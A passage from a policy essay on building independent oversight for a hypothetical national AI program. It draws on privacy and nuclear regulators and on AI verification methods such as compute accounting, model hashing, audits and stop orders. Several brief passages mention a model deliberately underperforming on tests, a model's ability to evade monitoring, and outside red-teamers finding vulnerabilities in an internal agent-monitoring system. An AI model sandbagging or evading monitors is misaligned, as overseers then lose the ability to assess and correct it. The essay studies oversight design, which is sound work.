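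Two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them, writing that an unrestricted power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversaw (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). An appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his order and later held the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. On November 13, 2026, James was still urging judges to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

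The board's staff kept publishing reports. In September 2025, PCLOB (2025) said that the intelligence agencies had adopted the promised safeguards and that it knew of no significant breach. In April 2026, a staff report praised Section 702, the law that let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. One critic called it "a BethCLOB report", while the board replied that it was following rules its full membership had adopted in 2024 (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)). Section 702 expired that June, but existing court orders allowed the surveillance to continue for up to a year (Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026)).

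Both staff reports may be right, but a European reader has less reason to believe them than before, because the board now has only one member and nobody from the other party can publish a dissent. The complaints system has also hardly been tested. PCLOB (2025) disclosed in November that the intelligence director's office had received only one qualifying complaint since July 2023. It was still pending, so the board could not yet certify that the system worked.

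#### The Latombe case and the 2026 ruling

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's third finding. He argued that the review court was not an independent tribunal (eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*) and that American agencies collected data in bulk without proper oversight. The General Court rejected his case on September 3, 2025. It accepted the safeguards for the American judges and noted that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can change or cancel its finding (SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*).

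The judges assessed American oversight as it stood in 2023, when the Commission approved it, so they did not decide whether it was still good enough after the removals. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the Court of Justice had previously looked at the facts at the time of the challenge. An assessment as of 2023 would not help a treaty partner, because State B needs to know whether State A's overseer is independent this year. Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025).

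In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court then damaged another part of the arrangement by striking down FTC commissioners' for-cause removal protection. The Commission had relied on the FTC to make American companies keep their privacy promises, and its decision expressly cited that protection. A month later, the chair of the EU's data protection board asked the Commission to assess the consequences (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). The Commission promised to "carefully analyze" them (Newman (2026), in *EU Commission to study US court's Slaughter ruling*).

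Christakis and his co-authors argue that the review court survives because *Slaughter* limits what Congress can impose on a president, not what the executive imposes on itself. Verfassungsblog suggests repairing the FTC's position the same way, with an executive order protecting the staff who handle European data, but doubts there is enough good faith to expect one. Many Europeans thought the court's protections were weak because they lacked a statute, but they may now be sturdier than the FTC's statutory ones, at least until a president repeals them.

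As of November 19, 2026, the arrangement was still in force, and more than 3,700 companies were taking part. The Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems had announced a new case but not filed it (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). American and European officials said at a conference that *Slaughter* did not threaten the arrangement, though the European official described the Commission's assessment as ongoing. The Commission still treats the depleted privacy board as a partner. Michael McGrath, the Commission's justice commissioner, met Williams in July to discuss the board's role, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

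The Commission has its own conflict of interest. Finding American oversight inadequate would disrupt trade worth a great deal to European companies, so the Commission has a reason to be easily satisfied. Schrems and Latombe did not have this conflict, and without challengers like them the first two arrangements might still be in force.

### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after Chernobyl and adopted in 1994, contains the closest thing in international law to a ban on self-regulation. Article 8 requires each party to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires "an effective separation" between the regulator and any organization concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The convention covers only civilian power plants on land, so it would not have applied to Rocky Flats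 or Savannah River. It has no inspectors or penalties. Each party writes a report every three years, and the others read it and ask questions at a meeting.

Japan joined the convention while its industry ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 2001 the government gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) but kept the agency inside the reorganized ministry. Officials moved between jobs regulating nuclear power and jobs promoting it. A separate commission in the prime minister's office was supposed to double-check NISA's work, but it could not give orders to the power companies.

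In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy promoters, although it suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer. In 2011 the utility Chubu Electric admitted that NISA had asked it in August 2007 to fill seats at a public meeting with supporters and have them ask favorable questions. The IAEA team could read the laws and interview officials, but it was unlikely to hear about such requests.

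On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry with the power to demand documents called the accident "profoundly manmade" in its July 2012 report. Regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its electricity, but Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, did not make Tepco prepare for such a tsunami. NISA also knew of measures that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered after the 2001 terrorist attacks to keep American reactors cool if they lost power, but it did not pass them on. The inquiry thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

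According to the inquiry, the regulators lacked the expertise to challenge the companies and worried that stricter rules would invite lawsuits against existing plants. NISA's place in the ministry was therefore only part of the problem, because moving the same officials to a separate agency would not have taught them to question Tepco's figures.

In 2012 parliament replaced NISA and the commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints the authority's five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it belongs to the environment ministry only for administrative purposes. The law generally bars its officials from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, to stop the old exchange of staff. In 2013 the authority issued stricter rules and applied them to existing plants.

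In November 2024 the authority rejected an operator's application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But political pressure has not disappeared. In 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for a change that let reactors run beyond 60 years, and the dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, complained that they had been rushed to meet the government's timetable for legislation.

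Foreign governments got less from the reform than Japanese citizens did. Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require safer designs for new plants and improvements to existing ones. The United States and Russia resisted an amendment, and the parties instead adopted a non-binding declaration in Vienna in February 2015. Governments also agreed to encourage more visits by IAEA experts, though a country can still decline to invite them.

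In 2023 Japan's new regulator approved the release of treated water from Fukushima into the sea, and the IAEA found the plan consistent with international safety standards. China wanted more assurance and banned all Japanese seafood. In September 2024 the two governments agreed on wider monitoring that let Chinese experts take their own samples, and in June 2025 China began to lift the ban. It stopped imports again that November, during a dispute over Taiwan. A strong regulator, international approval and direct sampling together settled the technical question for a few months, until China's interests changed.

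### How far these cases reach

In these cases, foreign governments could usually act without the regulator's permission. China could bar Boeing aircraft from its airspace, and Europe could stop data transfers. State B has no comparable way to stop a training run in State A. It can abandon its own limits in response, but that would increase the danger that led it to sign the treaty.

Foreign governments also tended to learn of failures from events that nobody could hide, such as two aircraft crashes and three reactor meltdowns. If State A trains a model past 10^26 operations without disclosing it, there may be no visible event for other governments to investigate.

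The data case comes closest to a national AI program because the American overseers were watching secret national security work that Europeans could not see. Europe's continued acceptance of the arrangement is limited evidence that State B would accept similar oversight, because the Commission wanted the arrangement to last, the two sides are mostly allies, and the harm at stake was a loss of privacy. State B would have the same kind of evidence but would fear that a mistake could leave it at a decisive military disadvantage, so its officials would probably reject the oversight if they had doubts.

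China's part in the 737 MAX review is the best sign that rivals can use each other's regulators. Chinese experts sat on a panel examining an American agency during a trade war, and China eventually cleared the aircraft. But Chinese passengers were flying on the 737 MAX, so both governments wanted the fault found. Two AI rivals might both want the cause found if a model escaped human control, but probably not if one of them had exceeded a training limit.

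## What an AI compliance body would have to check

If State A trained a model past 10^26 operations without telling State B, most of the evidence would be in the program's buildings and records. State A's compliance body would need to know what evidence to ask for and how engineers might have altered it.

Three studies have examined how one government could check another's AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheat would be a well-resourced state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers can split a training run among distant data centers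 with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms may quickly get far more out of the same chips, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. A national AI program would make the last two likely.

In these studies the checker is a foreign rival, so many of the methods are designed to prove a claim without revealing the models, data or code behind it. A domestic body with security clearances could inspect them directly, but it would still depend on machines that the program's engineers operate.

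### Counting the operations in a training run

The treaty requires notification of any training run above 10^26 operations. The most direct evidence of a run's size is the program's training log, which records when each job ran, on how many chips and how fast. If the log also records which saved copy of the model each job started from, the body can see that State A's extension continued the original run. The program could leave this out of a summary, so the body needs the raw logs and the saved copies.

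Engineers could also keep a whole job out of the log. Scher and Thiergart's remedy is "compute accounting", in which the checker adds up the work the chips could have done, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. State A's 30,000 chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations in a year. Hiding a run of 10^26 operations would take about 26 percent of that capacity, but a program that has declared a run of 9 × 10^25 can cross the threshold by hiding another 10^25, or 2.6 percent. Repairs and failed jobs could plausibly explain a gap of that size, so the accounting would have to be very precise.

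The accounts start with an inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. They prefer tracking chips through the narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find. State A's body would therefore need purchase records from the whole government, since an intelligence agency could buy chips and lend them to the program. It would also have to visit fairly small sites, because several groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together.

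Power records can show that a hall was busy when it was logged as idle. The electricity supplier has its own copy, so the records are harder to alter. They are much less useful for telling training from other work, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish the two if a state were trying to disguise a run. Power is also an imprecise way to count operations. If the body misjudged the chips' speed by 10 percent, its yearly total would be off by 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times what State A needs to hide.

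Network records are more revealing, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections out of each group of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links between its own chips but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The body would need to inspect the cables regularly but would not need to see any code.

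The body can also test the log by repeating some of the work. It picks a segment at random, runs the same code on the same data from the copy saved at the segment's start, and compares the result with the copy saved at its end. Suppose a log of 10^26 operations has 3,000 segments and a tenth of them are false. Repeating 30 segments would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false one. Those 30 segments are 1 percent of the work, and 300 chips could repeat them in about 96 days.

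A partial repeat of the logged training would catch invented entries but not missing ones. If State A's log were accurate up to 9 × 10^25 operations but stopped before the extension, every segment would pass. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool such a repeat is an unsolved problem.

### Which methods depend on the program's staff

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the work a state declares and making sure it has no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. They propose six "layers", each of which could in principle do both if fully built. The table adds the chip count that Scher and Thiergart describe.

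| Method | Does it depend on the program's staff? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person | Only to show inspectors every site | Possible now |
| Security features inside chips that record their work | Little, if the chips are secure and their makers honest | Some features are common; unsolved problems remain, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Little, if both sides have vetted the devices | Needs new devices and, for the strongest versions, new hardware around the chips |
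| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated computations | Staff supply the code and data to repeat | Needs sensors, sealed enclosures and small trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Yes, someone must come forward | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Yes, guilty staff must lie badly or contradict one another | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | It can work without their cooperation | Already in use, with unclear effectiveness |

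Most of the methods that depend least on staff aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Taps and meters also can't detect work in an undeclared building, so the search for hidden sites would depend mainly on chip records, informants and intelligence.

According to the Oxford report, rules on data center computing could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart thought most of their methods needed years of research. But they thought that in under two years engineers could probably design and test one version of a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. Engineers could then fit the processor to existing chips. Two years later, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described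 non-expert, wrote in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. He concluded that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

State A's body could start sooner, because it could read the logs while engineers were still developing ways to check them in secret. Its costs would depend heavily on how many chips it had to buy. Replacing all 30,000 at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $900 million, six times the yearly staff budget of $150 million in the earlier example. A separate cluster of 300 chips for repeating computations would cost only $9 million at the same price. The Oxford report's plan calls for larger investments in special hardware for the data centers and in a separate data center that both states have checked and can use for confidential tests.

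### Testing a model before anyone uses it

For the treaty's second duty, the body must establish that the program tested the right model, that the tests were good enough, and that they were finished before internal use began. The program holds all the evidence, and it could test a weaker version, choose easy tests, or let engineers use the model while the tests were still running.

Identifying the model is relatively simple. The body can compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. If the hash of the model in daily use differs from the one in the test report, the program has changed the model since the test. To compare the hashes, the body needs access to the weights. A foreign checker could not expect that access, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using a sealed area of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. They caution that today's chips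 may not be secure enough against a state.

The quality of the tests is a harder problem, which better hardware won't solve. The science of evaluation is at an early stage, and a model may deliberately do badly on them. Baker and colleagues add that a rule can be fully verified and still miss the danger it was meant to prevent, because a model that scores below a limit on one test may be dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure. The task is also getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The body would need to run its own tests, perhaps with help from CAISI's staff, as well as read the program's results.

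The timing depends on what counts as use. Engineers have to run a model during training to see whether it works, and they can start relying on it for their own research without a formal release. The treaty would have to define where testing ends and use begins. The body could then check the access logs, which record who ran the model, when and for what. METR found a similar date valuable when it studied Anthropic, because the day a model became available to most employees showed when the company began to benefit from it, even if the model was never released publicly (Brinsa).

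Internal use may also leave evidence outside the access logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report what share of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee what AI agents do, and how they divide their computing power. If the share of research done by AI jumped at State A's program before any new model had passed its tests, the body would have good reason to check whether the program was using an untested one.

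### Incidents, security and the people who know

Under the treaty's third duty, State A must report a serious incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. The evidence is in security alerts, records of who copied which files, and staff messages. If the program decides which of these to pass on, it can call an incident minor or never record it. The body would therefore need its own live copy of the alerts, including those the security team dismissed.

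Even that could not prove that nothing happened, since a skilled thief may set off no alert. The Oxford report rates this kind of duty as harder to verify than limits on training. According to the report, states could not currently verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and might or might not be able to after five years of work.

The body could learn more by staging a harmless imitation of a theft, without warning the security team, to see whether anyone noticed and how long the report took to arrive. In a similar exercise, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems.

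Staff interviews could support all three duties, and large programs are easier to check this way. If 50 people know about the extended training run, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing it in a private interview, the chance that at least one will do so is 92 percent. If only five know, the chance falls to 23 percent. A director planning a violation would therefore keep the group small and loyal. The body should choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the interviews, and include technicians who may not know that what they saw was important. Baker and colleagues also consider how to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them. This protection matters more when the state is also the employer.

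### Why a limit of 10^26 operations is not enough

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some were well below that threshold. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) attributed the disclosure to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, made the same statement and said outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN wrote that the figures included the later stages of training and considered this very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute.

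If State A's engineers were as efficient, they could build a frontier model without having to test it or notify State B. The model would then surprise State B even if every record and certificate were accurate.

The threshold may not be useless yet. A commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might have used more. He guessed that newer training methods might get about three times as much from each operation. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would now take 10^26, and another threefold gain would cut that to about 3.3 × 10^25.

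McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed its training was more efficient. That expectation makes the proposal somewhat more credible, though the claim of efficiency also promotes the company's engineering.

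Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would give the compliance body more to watch, because about 3,000 chips could reach 10^25 in the 96 days that 30,000 need for 10^26. The change would also help only temporarily. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, those gains would offset the tenfold reduction in about two years.

### Measuring what a model can do

A treaty could instead set limits on capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity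 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that this was the right measure but considered it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and raised three objections. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when developers teach them to solve problems and write code. Developers can change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. A limit on loss might also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A lower loss means better prediction, and the index is Anthropic's version of a score that combines many tests of ability.

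| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores far higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower than both o1 and o3. A treaty that limited only loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the most advanced.

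The practical advantage of loss is that a compliance body could measure it quickly on a text it chooses. The two states would have to agree on the text and the code, because companies currently use their own code and only the trends are comparable. They would also have to keep the text secret, or an AI program could train its models on it. A capability index is closer to what State B fears, but its component tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right.

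Kaplan favors combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The treaty could likewise require notice when a model crosses any one of several limits. State A would send more notices about harmless models, but anyone in its program trying to hide a dangerous model would have to keep it below every limit or falsify several kinds of evidence.

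### Four levels of assurance

These checks can vary in thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular AI system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and cover risks across the whole organization. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. According to the paper, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons.

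Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for private auditors of companies, whose findings would inform customers, investors, insurers and regulators. A rival state has to worry more about deliberate deception than most of those groups do. State B would therefore want AAL-4 unless it had other evidence, such as its own intelligence, that let it accept a lower level.

A compliance body could probably aim for AAL-2 from the start. An audit at that level can draw on training records, governance papers and staff interviews, and examine how a developer uses its models internally. The proposal also calls for findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. State A's yearly certificate could be out of date within weeks if engineers resumed training a model that had already passed its tests.

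### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a useful example of outside review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data, Bot Mutiny reported.

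Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On the capability index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

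According to Brinsa, METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which METR would have described as roughly twofold. METR could make this correction because it had read the private version of the report and the data behind it. A reviewer with only the public report would have had little reason to object.

McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's redaction of most of the key evidence made METR's conclusion harder to check. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and he suggested that Anthropic might have made the same gain a year later. METR may have seen evidence against this, but readers can't tell because of the redactions.

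Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. It could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

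Anthropic has said it plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with access comparable to its own risk assessors' access. That would be better than METR's terms, but Anthropic would still be granting the access voluntarily. State A's compliance body would need a legal right to the records, above all those showing how the program used its chips, because a director who had approved a hidden extension would want to cancel that check first.

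## How a compliance body for a national AI program could be built

State A's compliance body would need other powers besides a legal right to see records. The best arrangement is probably a regulator in a department that does not run the program, together with an auditor who reports to the legislature. Most American proposals deal only with private companies, and the most detailed plan for a government project puts its overseers inside the project.

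### Mandate, appointments and money

The law must say that the body regulates the government's own program. Otherwise the program's lawyers can claim an exemption, as DOE did when environmentalists tried to apply the waste laws to its plants. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has this gap because it applies to a "person" who builds an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, and a secret program would not be selling its system. A better law would cover every large training run by or for the government, including runs by contractors and intelligence agencies.

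A statute takes time to write, and its definitions soon go out of date. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that definition only if Congress approved the change by resolution. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule. State A could let its regulator lower the threshold alone but require a legislative vote to raise it.

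Postponing the definitions is risky too. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyzes a regulatory plan OpenAI published in June, cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

If the program's director chose the body's leaders, he would pick people unlikely to trouble him. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write rules and receive incident reports, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, though the department's other under secretaries need one. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, attributes this to a quirk of naming.

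Senate confirmation would give legislators a say in who serves. Members could stay until their successors arrived, so that a president could not empty the body by letting terms expire. However, confirmation can take months, and it is hard to judge who is qualified. Hastings-Woodhouse cited a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

The compliance body's funding should not pass through the program's budget, because a program director who had to save money would cut inspectors before engineers. A legislature could give the body a fixed share of the program's spending, but the body would then gain whenever the program grew. A separate multi-year appropriation avoids that problem, though it would make it harder for legislators to discipline an overseer that wasted money.

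### Staff, access and computing power

Inspectors who cannot read a training log have to accept the program's account of it, as Japan's nuclear regulators accepted Tepco's. Khan notes that the US government lacks the model access, methods and talent needed to evaluate frontier AI. ARI suggests recruiting staff with the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. The staff would be expensive, and they would need security clearances, which the program's department should not control. DOE's 2022 agreement with the DNFSB let DOE refuse access to people without a clearance. If a director could also cancel clearances, he could shut out any inspector he disliked.

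Inspectors should be able to see records without requesting each one, because managers ignored the DNFSB's requests in 2026. ARI proposes a standing team modeled on the Federal Reserve's examiners at the largest banks. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board of her proposed project the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have.

State A's body could also keep live copies of the chip scheduler's records and the security alerts. Anyone who wanted to refuse access would then have to cut the feed, and the inspectors would notice at once. But the copies would also give spies a second set of records to steal.

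The compliance body needs some computing power of its own, or the program could block its tests by saying it had no machines to spare. The 300-chip cluster described earlier would be cheap to buy. Securing it would cost more, because the body must load a model's weights to test it, and a copy in another building gives thieves another target. The body could keep the cluster in a locked room at the program's site and hold the only keys, but it would still depend on the program for electricity.

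### Stopping work, protecting staff and publishing results

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before its release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with the evaluations. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. ARI would also let senior officials halt training and internal use. Their order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

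A three-day stop order would add about 3 percent to a 96-day training run. At $2 per chip per hour, idling 30,000 chips for that long would cost about $4.3 million. A national program could easily absorb that once, but not if the body kept issuing or extending such orders.

Court review suits a dispute between a government and a company better than one between a regulator and a program that both answer to the president. American judges are reluctant to settle arguments within the executive branch. In State A, the president would probably have to decide whether to extend the order, and the law could require that decision to be in writing.

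Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of her board to agree before the project began training a model, moved to the later stages of training, used the model internally or expanded its permissions. Any technician could also halt a run through one designated colleague, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power.

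Those technicians will often know about a violation before an inspector does. Hastings-Woodhouse found that American whistleblower law might not protect them. Nobody has tested whether it covers people who use an agency's internal dissent channel. The rules for contractors protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about AI's risks. An unreported training run might pose no such danger, so State A's law should protect any honest report of a suspected treaty violation. The law could limit leaks by naming the cleared people who may receive these reports.

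A well-founded report does little good if the program's superiors can suppress it, so the body should have to publish whether the yearly certificate is in force and how many of the body's requests the program has refused. Neither disclosure reveals how a model works. ARI proposes a similar compromise for reports on how far AI has automated a company's research. The government would receive the confidential details, and the public would receive a yearly summary. Companies would have four business days to report an important change, which is longer than the invented treaty allows for reporting a serious incident.

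### Four designs and how to combine them

| Design | Main strength | How others could weaken it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside the program | It learns of problems first | The director controls its budget and its staff's careers | Outsiders have little reason to believe it |
| Advisory board | It offers expert criticism that the program must answer | Managers withhold information, or the president leaves seats empty | It cannot stop a run |
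| Regulator in another department | It inspects daily and can stop a run | The president replaces its leaders | It causes delays and widens the circle of people who know secrets |
| Auditor reporting to the legislature | It can tell legislators what the president would prefer to hide | The program refuses records, or legislators lose interest | It usually arrives after the event |

The inside office, the regulator and the auditor complement each other. The office would keep the records and send the first notice of an incident, because nobody else could reliably meet a 72-hour deadline. The regulator would check the records, issue or refuse the certificate, and stop runs. The auditor would examine both the regulator and the program. An advisory board adds less once a regulator exists, though it could serve as the regulator's panel of outside experts.

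The auditor is worth its cost only if it collects its own evidence, just as a second aircraft regulator adds little if it copies the first. In the earlier example, State B was 88 percent confident after one independent body issued a certificate. Clean findings from two such bodies would raise that to about 96 percent if their mistakes were unrelated.

It also matters which department houses the regulator. If DOE or the Pentagon ran an American program, the Commerce Department would be the obvious choice because it would have less to gain from the program's success, though it has less experience with secret work than either. Moving the evaluators into the White House, as the administration planned for three senior officials in October, would put them next to the people most eager to win the AI race.

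### Stopping work when the overseer cannot see

The history of the DNFSB also suggests that large training runs should stop automatically if the program denies the regulator access or the regulator loses its quorum. DOE faced no consequences from the DNFSB's troubles, but under this rule the director would need a working regulator to keep training.

The rule could allow 72 hours to restore access and perhaps 30 days to restore a quorum. If either deadline passed, engineers would save a copy of the model and pause all work except securing the model or dealing with an incident. The resident inspectors, not the program, would decide whether access had failed.

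Opponents of the program could abuse this rule by refusing to confirm new members. State A could guard against that with a list of temporary members, approved in advance, who would serve until the legislature voted. The legislature could enforce the rule by barring the program from spending money on large runs while the regulator lacked access or a quorum. An American official who knowingly spends money that Congress has withheld can face criminal charges.

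### Do current proposals separate the developer from the evaluator?

The Department of Energy (DOE) has begun to develop AI on a large scale. President Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directed the energy secretary to build and run a computing platform for training scientific models and AI agents. It compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Genesis Mission falls short of a national AI program because it is meant for science, not for building the most capable general models.

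The order's reporting arrangements would be a poor model for a compliance body. The secretary runs the platform, is responsible for its security and reports on its progress each year. The report goes to the president through the White House budget office and the science adviser, who also leads the mission. The order creates no separate body to check the secretary's reports.

Before the Genesis Mission existed, Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, argued in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that DOE should help develop AI and help make it safe. He had good reasons, since DOE has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and nearly 80 years of practice guarding nuclear secrets. But he wrote that its roughly 14,000 federal officials supervise more than 95,000 contractors "at least theoretically!" He also recommended the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which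 gave the Atomic Energy Commission its conflicting jobs, as a model for AI legislation.

A 2024 Senate bill, now defunct, would have given the Department of Energy $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024).

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a program inside DOE to test companies' models. Companies would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they took part. DOE also runs the Genesis Mission, so the same secretary would be building AI and judging other developers' AI. The bill also asks DOE to propose ways to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". If the government nationalized the models and gave them to DOE, the evaluators would work for the department that develops the models they test.

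The bill's penalty would not help much either. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would total $96 million over a 96-day run, or about 0.1 percent of a $100 billion yearly budget, and a government program would be paying it to the government.

| Proposal | Developer | Evaluator | Are they separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A central government project | A board with binding powers, plus an internal audit team | Separate teams in one project |
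| Genesis Mission | DOE | None apart from DOE | No |
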